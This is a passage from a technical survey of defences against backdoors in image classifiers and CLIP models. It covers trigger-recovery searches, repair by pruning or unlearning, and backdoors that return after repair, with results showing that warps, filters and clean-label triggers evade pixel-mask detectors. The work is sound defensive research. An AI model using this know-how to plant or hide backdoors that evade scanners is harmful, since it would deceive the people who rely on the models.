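The structure of a convolutional network can add a further mismatch. Its filters respond to the same small pattern wherever it occurs, and pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, discard small differences in position. A slightly shifted copy of the trigger may therefore work too. If the trigger was always in one place during training, the model tolerates little shifting, but random cropping or resizing of the training images makes it more tolerant because the trigger is shifted and resized too. Xiang and colleagues turned off this augmentation when training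 the model for their search so that it would learn the original pattern and not altered versions of it.

According to Wang and colleagues, the Trojan Attack tunes a few chosen neurons but also affects others, so a wider range of triggers can activate the backdoor. The search then returns the smallest of these triggers, which may not resemble the attacker's.

The search recovers a working trigger, which may not be the one the attacker uses, and it can miss other working triggers. When Wang and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign model with nine triggers, identical white squares in different positions that all led to the same class, one run of the search found only one of them. A repair that removes one working trigger can therefore leave another in place.

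### Whether people can recognise a planted trigger

A person might still recognise the attacker's trigger from an imperfect reconstruction. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. Four of the triggers were patches: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. The other four were everyday objects already in the photograph, such as a fork or a doughnut. The patches worked on 92–98% of images and the styles on 82–100%, but the objects on only 31–43%.

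The researchers compared nine methods of generating images that reveal what drives the model towards a given class. One was TABOR, which extends the *Neural Cleanse* search with extra penalties on the trigger's shape. Each method produced 100 images per backdoor, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each backdoor, participants picked the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

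No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. TABOR was among the worst, with no convincing evidence of success, even though the researchers had reproduced its published results on small triggers and then tuned it for ImageNet. The best methods included two that use an image generator to design patches and one that finds natural pictures with a similar effect on the network. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods was generally successful with the style triggers.

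This is good evidence that a person cannot rely on a mask search to show what the attacker used when the trigger is large and detailed. The evidence is weaker for a small square in a fixed corner, because the patches in this study measured 64 by 64 pixels, and the researchers had varied their colours and positions, added noise and blurred their edges before training. But the survey made the task easier than it would be in practice, where a defender has no list of eight candidates to choose from. Casper and colleagues warn that results from 12 backdoors may depend on details of the survey.

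CLIP, a model that relates images to text, did worse than people on the matching task. Far stronger image models have been released since, so this result is weak evidence of how well a newer model would do.

A follow-up contest invited new methods for the same purpose. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe four of the entries, which introduced new techniques and set a new record on the 2023 benchmark. They conclude that it was still difficult to help people diagnose backdoors reliably.

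### Inferring the type of attack from captured images

Sometimes somebody has noticed strange misclassifications and kept the pictures, so the defender has those as well as the model. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses ten such pictures per model to work out what kind of attack produced them. It also needs 100 clean images, the source and target classes, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic pictures.

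BEAGLE splits each captured image $x'$ into a clean picture and a trigger, and it tries two descriptions of how they came together. The first, patching, is the usual mask formula. Solving it for the original pixel gives

$$x=\frac{x'-m\,d}{1-m}$$

If a captured pixel has the value 130, the mask value is 0.3 and the pattern value is 200, the original pixel was (130 − 0.3 × 200)/(1 − 0.3) = 100. Where the mask is 1, nothing of the original pixel remains, so the GAN has to generate a replacement.

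The other description, transforming, treats each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. A simple colour filter needs only the weight of the pixel itself, while a trigger that warps the image also needs the neighbours' weights.

The defender initially knows neither the clean picture nor the trigger, so the method optimizes them together. The model has to assign the clean picture to its true class, and the trigger has to make the model assign both that picture and the 100 clean images to the target class. Combining the clean picture and the trigger must also reproduce the captured image. BEAGLE runs this search with both descriptions and keeps the one that performs better.

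The fitted values point to the type of attack. A mask that is almost entirely zeros and ones suggests a pasted patch, while a constant mask suggests that the attacker blended in a second picture. BEAGLE was tested on seven attacks, with five models for each, and sorted the examples into 11 groups. Five of the attacks formed one group each. The other two, which both blend in a picture, formed three groups each, one for each picture used. The recovered triggers worked on 91–100% of images.

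Knowing a backdoor's type helps find the same kind in other models, even though each model has its own trigger. For polygon patches in TrojAI models, Cheng and colleagues summarised examples from 20 models and found a typical size of about 1,033 to 1,600 pixels. They then ran an ordinary trigger search with an added penalty for masks outside that range. Across five types of attack, scanners built this way classified 88–98% of models correctly. Applying the recovered triggers directly to the other models classified only 55–83% correctly, even with the best possible threshold for each type.

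The method depends on having examples of the right type of trigger. Scanners built from patch and filter attacks were 50% and 53% accurate, close to chance, on a mix of clean models and models with a warping trigger. A scanner built from warping examples was 93% accurate.

### Tracing the poisoned training images

A defender who has the training set can also use a recovered pattern to help find the images used to plant the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues do this by subtracting the pattern from training images. Suppose the attacker added a faint pattern to a picture of a car and labelled it as a truck. Subtracting the pattern restores the original picture, apart from small differences where pixel values had reached the end of their range, and the model should then classify it as a car. Subtracting the same pattern from a real picture of a truck should not change the model's classification.

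The researchers build this test into the search. For each pair of classes, they look for a change $v$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\log\big(1-p_t([x-v]_c)\big)+\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\log p_t([x+v]_c)$$

$D_s$ and $D_t$ are the training images labelled $s$ and $t$, and $p_t$ is the model's probability for class $t$. The first term rewards a change whose removal takes images out of class $t$. The second is the familiar term, which rewards a change that sends images of class $s$ to $t$. The search starts from zero and stops once 95% of the images in $D_s$ change class. After the anomaly test flags a pair, the defender subtracts its pattern from every image with the target label and discards those that the model no longer assigns to that class. The defender doesn't need to know that any of the training images are clean.

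Xiang and colleagues tested this on 18 attacks, with a wide and a narrow network for each. Each attack used 500 to 600 poisoned images, and the target class had 5,000 clean ones. Subtraction caught between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged between 0% and 21% of the clean ones. At the highest false-alarm rate, the defender would discard about 1,045 clean images to remove 468 poisoned ones. Even so, accuracy on clean images did not fall after retraining on the remaining images, and the triggers worked on at most 4.9% of images, down from at least 86%.

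Activation clustering, a rival method, splits each class into two groups by the network's internal activity and discards the smaller one. It often had fewer false alarms than subtraction on the wide network, but it did badly on the narrow one, even though the researchers gave it the true target class. In one case it caught 23% of the poisoned images and flagged 42% of the clean ones, while subtraction caught 98% and flagged 9.5%.

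Subtraction works for triggers that the attacker added to the image's pixel values. A solid patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so subtracting its colours does not restore the original image. The defender can instead search the images with the target label for the recovered patch, if it resembles the planted one closely enough to match.

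## Using the recovered trigger to filter inputs and repair the model

Discarding a backdoored model is the safest response, but a defender may find no other supplier of a model for the task and may have too few images to train a new one. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using a recovered trigger on their four poisoned models and the two Trojan Attack models. In order of increasing effort, these were filtering incoming images, removing neurons, and retraining the model.

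### Filtering incoming images

The defender can filter inputs without changing the model. The defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity rises most. For each new image, the filter averages the activity of those neurons and rejects the image if the average is above a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images.

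Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the original trigger. At a threshold that rejected 5% of the clean images, the filter missed under 1.63% of the triggered images in each of the four poisoned models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models, because the recovered trigger activates largely different neurons from the original trigger in those models.

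A false-alarm rate of 5% is high if attacks are rare. A system that receives 10,000 clean images and ten triggered ones would reject about 500 clean images to stop those ten. That may be acceptable for face recognition at a door where a guard can check anyone the system rejects, but not in a car that has to act on every frame.

### Removing neurons

The defender can instead prune the network, which here means permanently setting the output of trigger-related neurons to zero. Wang and colleagues used the same neuron ranking as for the filter and pruned from the highest-ranked neuron down until the model stopped responding to the recovered trigger. In the German traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the original trigger's success rate to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points.

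The top 1% of neurons are enough to activate the backdoor, but removing only those does not disable it, because networks are highly redundant and lower-ranked neurons can still activate it. The choice of layer also matters. In the YouTube Face model, pruning the small second-to-last layer lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, the trigger's success rate fell below 1% in all four poisoned models. This required removing no more than 8% of the neurons and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

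Pruning failed on Trojan Square, one of the Trojan Attack models. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3%. A real defender has only the recovered trigger and would have concluded that the repair had nearly succeeded. Any repair can mislead a defender who tests it only with the same trigger used to make the repair.

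### Unlearning the trigger

Unlearning trains the model to give the right answer even when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained the model on this sample for one pass. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the whole training set. The next table gives the original trigger's success rate before and after this repair, and after two variants, one that used the original trigger instead of the recovered one and one that used only clean images.

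| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only | Clean accuracy, before → after repair with recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| German traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
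| Trojan Attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

In the four poisoned models, retraining on clean images alone barely weakens the backdoor, so the recovered trigger is clearly what makes unlearning effective. In the Trojan Attack models, retraining on clean images alone removes most or all of the backdoor. Unlearning therefore succeeds on Trojan Square mainly because any retraining easily disrupts that backdoor, even though the recovered trigger is a poor match for the original.

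The repair takes between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation needed to train a new model. However, it was tested on only a few kinds of trigger and with original training data, which a defender often lacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retested the *Neural Cleanse* repair on eight attacks against CIFAR-10 models, using 5% of the training data. After the repair, the BadNets trigger still worked on 1.4% of images, but the average across all eight attacks was 28%. Most of that average comes from SIG and Narcissus, whose triggers still worked on 99.6% and 80.9% of images. Both are clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong. The model learns the trigger together with the ordinary features of that class,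 which makes the two hard to separate.

### Several triggers for one target

When several triggers share a target class, as the nine white squares do in the traffic-sign model, one search may find only one of them, so the defender has to search again after repairing the model. The next search has to find a different trigger because the unlearned one no longer easily changes the model's prediction to the target class.

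Three rounds of search and unlearning brought the success rate of all nine triggers below 5%. Wang and colleagues got similar results on their other three datasets. Since there were fewer rounds than triggers, unlearning must also have weakened some triggers that the search had not recovered, probably because the squares differed only in position. Nine unrelated triggers might take more rounds. The defender doesn't know how many triggers there are, so the cycle should continue until there is no class that inputs can be moved into with an unusually small change.

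Repair can also work when detection fails. Wang and colleagues infected all 43 traffic-sign classes, so that no class stood out, then unlearned the recovered trigger for every class, which reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. In two other models, unlearning triggers for classes wrongly flagged as infected lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A defender can therefore repair classes that are only suspected of being infected.

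### Repair with one image per class

With very few images, retraining all the weights damages normal recognition. Chai and Chen, in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022), instead multiply every weight by a factor between 0 and 1. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $w$ the factors, and $v$ a change added to every image. The method solves

$$\min_{0\le w\le 1}\;\Big[\alpha\,L\big(f_{w\theta}(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|v\|_1\le\tau}L\big(f_{w\theta}(x+v),y\big)+\gamma\sum_i w_i\Big]$$

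where $L$ is the average loss on the correct labels. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, the second penalises weights that make the model vulnerable to the worst change $v$, and the third favours small factors. The method alternates between two updates:

1. Start $v$ at zero and take gradient steps that increase the loss. If the L1 norm of $v$ then exceeds $\tau$, multiply $v$ by $\tau/\|v\|_1$.
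2. Hold $v$ fixed and take gradient steps on $w$ that lower the whole objective, clipping each factor to between 0 and 1.

The pseudocode in the paper has the signs of both updates reversed, so these steps follow the objective instead. Multiplying $v$ by a constant differs from the projection in PGD. Projecting to the nearest point within an L1 limit shrinks every large entry by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero. Rescaling leaves every non-zero entry non-zero, so the recovered change need not be sparse or resemble a patch. The change also has no target class, since any wrong answer increases the loss, so each round needs one search instead of one per class.

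Chai and Chen tested the method on CIFAR-10 models with five kinds of backdoor:

| Clean images available | Clean accuracy | Success of the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88–89% | 98–100% |
| 500 | 84–86% | 8–12% |
| 10, one per class | 70–78% | 9–11% |

In a ten-class test, a harmless trigger would have a success rate near 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. The repair therefore disabled the backdoors even with ten images, but it lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points. In the same setting, a rival method that retrains the weights left the triggers working on at least 89% of images.

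Much of the accuracy that remains after repair comes from recovering the trigger. An earlier version of the method looked for suspicious weights by perturbing the weights themselves. With ten images, adding the search for $v$ raised clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Without the limit $\tau$, the original triggers still worked on 12% to 37% of images, because the search can find a change that has little to do with the backdoor.

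### Backdoors that return

A repaired model may still carry traces of the backdoor in its weights, even if the trigger no longer works. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained repaired models in which the trigger had a low success rate. They used five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. Clean models did not learn the backdoor from so few examples, but the repaired models quickly did. After two of the best repairs, retraining brought the trigger's average success rate back up to about 82% and 85%. Models that had unlearned the attacker's real trigger were resistant to this retraining.

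Zhu, Wei and colleagues ran the same test on ten attacks. For BTI-DBF, a newer repair that also reconstructs and unlearns a trigger, the average attack success rate rose from 25% to 68% after retraining, and the rate for the BadNets trigger rose from 5% to 89%. When the model unlearned the real trigger instead, the average after retraining was only 10%, although the rate for a trigger that imitates reflections in glass still returned to 71%. The gap between the real and the reconstructed trigger is therefore much larger in this test than in Wang and colleagues' table.

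Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for traces of the backdoor after repair by comparing how backdoor-related neurons respond to triggered images in the repaired model, the original backdoored model and a clean model. They scored each repaired model on a scale from 0, if it responds like the clean model, to 1, if it responds like the backdoored one. Many repaired models scored high even though the trigger almost never worked on them. The measurement requires the original trigger and a clean model, so it is more useful to researchers than to defenders.

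### The backdoor as a region of feature space

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) explain such results by treating the backdoor as a region instead of a pattern. Their network reduces each image to 512 numbers, called its features, which the last layer uses to classify it. The trigger moves the features of many different images into a region that the last layer assigns to the target class. Any other pixel change that moves them there is an alternative trigger, even if it looks nothing like the original.

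They find the direction into this region by subtracting the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the backdoor direction $b$. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean images along $b$ without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

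If a pixel change shifts the features by $s$, the target's logit changes by $w_t\cdot s$, where $w_t$ holds the last layer's weights for the target class. Abad and colleagues found that $w_t\cdot b$ is large in a backdoored model, so any shift with a large component along $b$ favours the target. Because an image has thousands of pixel values and only 512 features, many different pixel changes can produce a similar shift. Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The argument makes such triggers plausible, but it doesn't establish how small they can be or whether a single trigger can work on many images.

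Their search for alternatives uses PGD to increase

$$J(x')=-\ell\big(f(x'),t\big)+\beta\,b\cdot\phi(x')$$

where $\phi(x')$ is the list of features and every pixel must stay within a fixed distance of its original value. They applied it to CIFAR-10 models after two standard repairs. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean model's internal activity.

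| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternatives, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternatives, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Slight warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

The success rate reported for alternative triggers in the paper's introduction is above 90%, higher than any figure in this table. Unlearning with the attacker's real trigger left many alternatives highly effective, and unlearning with the alternatives did no better. On CIFAR-10, the alternatives used in the repair still worked more than 95% of the time afterwards for every planted trigger except the one that varies with the image.

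These results don't establish that the backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues optimise a separate change for each image, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, and such attacks also succeed on clean models. They do not report running the same search on a clean model. Before any repair, plain targeted PGD, which doesn't use $b$, succeeded on 97% to 99% of images in three of the four CIFAR-10 models. Abad and colleagues add the term with $b$ because, as they acknowledge, success alone cannot show whether a change uses the backdoor. But a search that rewards movement along $b$ will find it whether or not it is needed for the attack to succeed. As they note, the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that works on many images.

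Zhu, Wei and colleagues propose that repairs target the region in feature space instead of individual pixel patterns. FeatureRE, an earlier trigger search, already constrains features as well as pixels. Their own repair similarly generates images whose features move in the estimated backdoor direction while their content stays recognisable, then trains the model on these images with the correct labels. The average success rate of their eight attacks fell to 1.4%, compared with 28% for *Neural Cleanse*. It was 12% after the retraining test on ten attacks. Accuracy fell by about four points.

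Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Their judgement does not depend on alternative triggers. Repairs in the TrojAI programme reduced the threat, but none could guarantee that a model was clean. The programme scored repairs of backdoored models by their fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{success before}-\text{success after}}{\text{success before}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

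A perfect repair scores 1. The score's reliability depends on the trigger used to measure it. For the pruned Trojan Square model, the first factor is about 0.9 when measured with the recovered trigger but 0.13 with the original.

### A checklist for judging a repair

1. Measure the recovered trigger's success on images used in neither the search nor the repair. Compare the result with the rate for a harmless trigger, not with zero.
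2. Search the repaired model again from new random starts, covering all class pairs if possible. Repeat the repair if any class or pair still needs an unusually small change.
3. Test triggers that played no part in the repair, such as those from other random starts, shifted copies and any captured attack images. The pruning of Trojan Square would have passed a test with the recovered trigger alone.
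4. Run the same searches on a clean model for the same task, if one is available. When Min and colleagues searched for changes that would reactivate a backdoor, their first version also fooled clean models.
5. Compare accuracy before and after the repair for every class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, describe a repair of a 100-class model that lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points but accuracy on the target class by 52. In another case, overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points while the worst class lost about 25. The target was never the worst class in 36 of their 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, so checking the target alone is not enough.
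6. Train a copy of the repaired model briefly on a few images with the recovered trigger and the target label, and do the same with a clean model. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, traces of it remain. Slow learning is weaker evidence of removal, because the attacker's real trigger might return faster.
7. Keep a filter running after the repair. Reese and colleagues recommend combining input rejection with model correction, since neither is reliable alone.

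## Triggers that are not small fixed patches

The mask search is designed for triggers that overwrite a few pixels with the same values in every image. It can still recover a large square, but the trigger's size no longer stands out. No single mask and pattern can describe a colour filter or a slight warp, so for these the search returns something other than the trigger.

### Patches that are too large

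Wang, Yao and colleagues tested larger white squares as triggers in their traffic-sign model, and detection failed when the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels in 32-by-32 images. The recovered mask was then about as large as the masks of clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold.

The limit differs between models because it depends on how large a change the clean classes need. *Neural Cleanse* detected squares covering up to 39% of the image in the 1,283-class YouTube Face model, but only 18% in the ten-class digit model. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that clean classes tend to need larger triggers when a model has more classes.

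Complicated triggers are less of a problem than large ones. *Neural Cleanse* detected squares filled with random colours in all four poisoned models, and triangles and checkerboards in the traffic-sign model.

### Changes that a pixel mask describes badly

A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. The mask formula can express this exactly. With a blend of 20%, every mask value is 0.2, and on a 32 by 32 image these values add up to about 205, more than the 196 of a solid 14 by 14 square. The search can still succeed if the backdoor responds to part of the pattern or to a fainter version of it.

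A colour filter computes each new pixel value from the old one. A uniform mask can reproduce a filter that fades the whole picture towards one colour, but not one that raises the contrast. Higher contrast makes dark pixels darker and bright pixels brighter, whereas a mask pulls both towards the same pattern value.

A warping attack shifts parts of the image slightly, so each pixel's new value depends on the original values of nearby pixels. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, and whether a value goes up or down depends on the original image. In an input-aware attack, a neural network generates a different pattern for each image.

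*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) ran the *Neural Cleanse* search on CIFAR-10 models with several of these triggers, using ten clean images per class. Each planted trigger worked on more than 95% of images. The table gives the success rate of the recovered triggers on new images.

| Planted trigger | Success of the trigger recovered by *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|
| Small yellow patch | 92% |
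| Blended picture | 91% |
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 90% |
| Three photo filters | 64–74% |
| Slight warp | 62% |
| Fewer colour levels | 56% |

For the last three rows, the search returns a fixed pattern that works only moderately well. Such a pattern is hard to distinguish from one found for a clean model. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the *Neural Cleanse* triggers for a clean CIFAR-10 model worked on 65.5% of images on average. *Neural Cleanse* detected 19 of 20 models with the patch, but only 2 of 20 with a photo filter and 8 of 20 with a warp. K-Arm, TABOR and TopoTrigger, which also use a pixel mask, detected at most 5 of the filter models and 9 of the warp models.

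### A wrong shape can point to the wrong class

*GARD* includes a controlled test of how InverTune, the repair method for image-text models, performs when it assumes the wrong trigger shape. InverTune identifies the target class by optimising a local patch, adding it to ordinary photographs and taking the most frequent prediction.

The researchers compared two backdoored models that both had "banana" as the target, one with a local trigger and the other with a trigger spread over the whole image. With the local trigger, the model classified 76.34% of the patched photographs as "banana", so InverTune chose the right class. With the spread-out trigger, InverTune wrongly chose "screen", which received 72.95% of the predictions, while "banana" received almost none. Because this percentage was nearly as high as the first, a defender would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

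The error also made InverTune's repair largely ineffective. With "screen" as the assumed target, the spread-out trigger still worked on 72.62% of images, down from 93.77% before the repair. Given the correct class and no other changes, InverTune reduced the rate to 3.45%.

A second model had a different whole-image trigger, whose target class was "mushroom". InverTune chose "maraca", which received only 8.7% of the predictions, while "mushroom" came seventh with 1.0%. Here the low percentage for the leading class could have alerted the defender.

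*GARD* searches, without choosing a target class, for changes that move an image's internal representation as far as possible. It does this once with a patch and once with a faint change to every pixel. On a model with a whole-image trigger, the faint change raised the probability of the backdoor's target class more than that of any other ImageNet class, while with the patch the target ranked 218th. On a model with a 16 by 16 trigger in the corner, the target ranked first with the patch and 147th with the faint change. The patch was 32 pixels wide and was in the centre of the image, so it didn't need to match the trigger's size or position.

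A defender can therefore run both searches. The signal may be weak, though, because the patch raised the target's average probability by only 3.43 percentage points. *GARD* uses both kinds of change to retrain the model, which reduced the success rates of six attacks on two networks to below 1%. This required 20,000 clean images, and with only 1,000, one whole-image trigger still worked on 87.59% of images.

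### Replacing the pixel mask

Three methods extend the search to filters, warps and patterns that vary with the image. Each trains a neural network to produce the altered image and uses the model's internal features to decide which alterations qualify as triggers. As before, let $g(x)$ be the outputs of a late convolutional layer and $h$ the rest of the model.

FeatureRE, introduced in 2022 by Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, puts the mask on the features. They observed that triggered images produce similar values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the picture contains. The method looks for a feature mask $M$ and an image-changing network $G$ that solve

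$$\min_{G,\,M}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(h((1-M)\,g(x)+M\,u),\,t\big)$$

Here $u$ is the average of $M\,g(G(x))$ over the clean images. The search writes these average values into the features of a clean image and checks whether the model then predicts class $t$. Three limits keep the solution from becoming arbitrary:

- $G(x)$ must stay close to $x$.
- The masked features must vary little from one altered image to another.
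- The mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

The search penalizes any value that exceeds its limit. It alternates between improving $G$ and improving $M$, much as the pixel search alternates between pattern and mask. It runs for each pair of source and target classes, and flags a pair if the edited features produce class $t$ more than 80% of the time.

UNICORN keeps a mask and pattern but also learns the space in which they apply. One network, $P$, converts the image into another representation, and a second, $Q$, converts it back:

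$$x'=Q\big((1-m)\,P(x)+m\,d\big)$$

If $P$ and $Q$ leave the image unchanged, this is the ordinary pixel formula. Otherwise, a small change in the learned representation can become a filter or a warp in the picture. The objective is

$$\ell(f(x'),t)+w_1\|Q(P(x))-x\|+w_2\|m\|-w_3\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x',x)+w_4 L_{\text{dis}}$$

The first penalty makes $Q$ reverse $P$, so the change must come from the mask. The second limits the mask to about 10% of the learned space. SSIM measures how similar two images look, with 1 meaning identical, and the search's target is at least 0.85.

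The last term, $L_{\text{dis}}$, tests whether the change acts independently of the picture's content. It combines a small group of feature values from a triggered image with the remaining features of a different clean image, and penalises the search if the model doesn't predict $t$. On one CIFAR-10 network, the recovered triggers worked on 94% of images on average with this term and 65% without it. Adding the term to *Neural Cleanse* helped much less, raising the success rate for a photo filter from 64% to 70% and detection accuracy from 52.5% to 55%. A pixel mask therefore describes a filter poorly even with a better objective.

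Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from what the defender does have, which is clean images with correct labels. Their method, BTI-DBF, first looks for a feature mask $B$ that selects the features needed for normal recognition:

$$\min_B\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(h(B\,g(x)),y\big)-\ell\big(h((1-B)\,g(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

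The model should give the right answer from the selected features and a wrong one from the rest. The second step trains $G$ to change the rest while leaving the selected features alone:

$$\min_G\sum_x\Big[\big\|B\,(g(x)-g(G(x)))\big\|-\big\|(1-B)\,(g(x)-g(G(x)))\big\|\Big],\qquad \|x-G(x)\|\le\tau$$

Suppose an image has features (2, 3, 1) and $B$ is (1, 1, 0). Changing the features to (2, 3, 6) gives 0 − 5 = −5, while changing them to (4, 3, 1) gives 2 − 0 = 2. The search favors the first change because its value is lower.

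Neither objective contains a target class, so BTI-DBF needs only one search for the whole model. On CIFAR-10 it took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. But the two steps would also produce a mask and altered images for a clean model, so the objectives alone can't be used to tell whether a backdoor exists. BTI-DBF is mainly a way to repair a model already suspected of having one.

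### How reliable the wider searches are

In their original tests, FeatureRE and UNICORN did much better than pixel masks on the harder triggers. FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 models with filter triggers, 18 of 20 with warp triggers and 19 of 20 with input-aware triggers, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models in each test. Because it searches every pair of classes, it also detected 9 of 10 models in which the trigger moves every class to the next one. UNICORN detected all 20 models with filter triggers and 18 of 20 with warp triggers, with one false alarm on 20 clean models. It took 2.7 times as long as *Neural Cleanse*.

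Xu and colleagues retested these methods alongside their own. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models per attack, each with a different target, and ran every search five times per model. The defender had 5% of the training images. They took the model's most frequent prediction on a method's altered images as the target that method had found, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time.

| Planted trigger | *Neural Cleanse* | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
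|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Slight warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware pattern | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Fewer colour levels | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE's figures for warps and input-aware patterns are hard to reconcile with its original results. The way Xu and colleagues determined the target may explain part of the discrepancy. FeatureRE requires the model to predict the target class from the edited features, but not from the altered image. It could therefore find the backdoor's neurons without producing images that the model assigns to the target.

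The repair results in Xu and colleagues' own tests support this reading. FeatureRE's repair reduced the warp's success rate to 0.02% and the input-aware trigger's to 0.39%, which would be surprising if FeatureRE usually searched in the wrong place. The repair failed on other triggers. Afterwards, the blended picture still worked on 40.5% of images and the reduced colour levels on 100%.

UNICORN has fewer discrepancies to explain, because its original tests did not include input-aware triggers and measured detection only for the patch, one filter and the warp. For reduced colour levels, the recovered trigger worked on 99% of images, but the tests did not show that the search would pick the correct class out of ten.

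BTI-DBF's near-perfect column also needs some caution, because it comes from the method's own developers and BTI-DBF did less well in later repair tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues. The method relies on ordinary and backdoor features being separable. Separating them does seem to matter, since without that step BTI-DBF identified the right class in only 22% to 68% of trials, depending on the attack.

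### A faint change to every pixel

Some whole-image triggers need neither a mask nor an image-changing network. *CLIP-Inspector*, from April 2026, uses plain projected gradient descent to find one additive change $v$ for each class $t$:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big[z_t(x+v)-\max_{j\neq t}z_j(x+v)\Big]$$

After every gradient step, the search clips each entry of $v$ to between −4/255 and 4/255, which is at most four brightness levels up or down. The score $z_j$ measures how well the image matches the name of class $j$. The loss rewards a lead over the strongest competing class, with no cap on the size of the lead.

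With this loss, the changes recovered for the true target in models with a faint whole-image trigger worked on 91% of images, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% when the search only raised the target's own score. The changes recovered for other classes worked on about 5% of images with all three losses.

*CLIP-Inspector* scans CLIP models that a provider has adapted by training a small extra network to adjust how the model represents class names. The trigger barely changes the image features, so methods that search those features for the backdoor have little to detect. However, *CLIP-Inspector* does not test FeatureRE or UNICORN on these models.

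*CLIP-Inspector* tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. It classified 47 correctly and had an AUC of 0.973. *Neural Cleanse* had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and Tao and colleagues' pixel-saving search had an AUC of 0.687. The paper explains that methods which favour sparse changes push a few pixels to extreme values, so they cannot reproduce a faint change to the whole image.

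The recovered change can reveal the target class even when it differs in kind from the trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* recovers a fixed pattern added to the image, which cannot reproduce a warp, but it still identified the target class in 8 of 10 models with a warp trigger. It also identified the target in all 10 models with a blended trigger and all 10 with a sparse, nearly invisible one. The remaining attack was the easiest test because its trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, had the same limit of 4/255 that the defender used. *CLIP-Inspector* identified 9 of those 10 targets.

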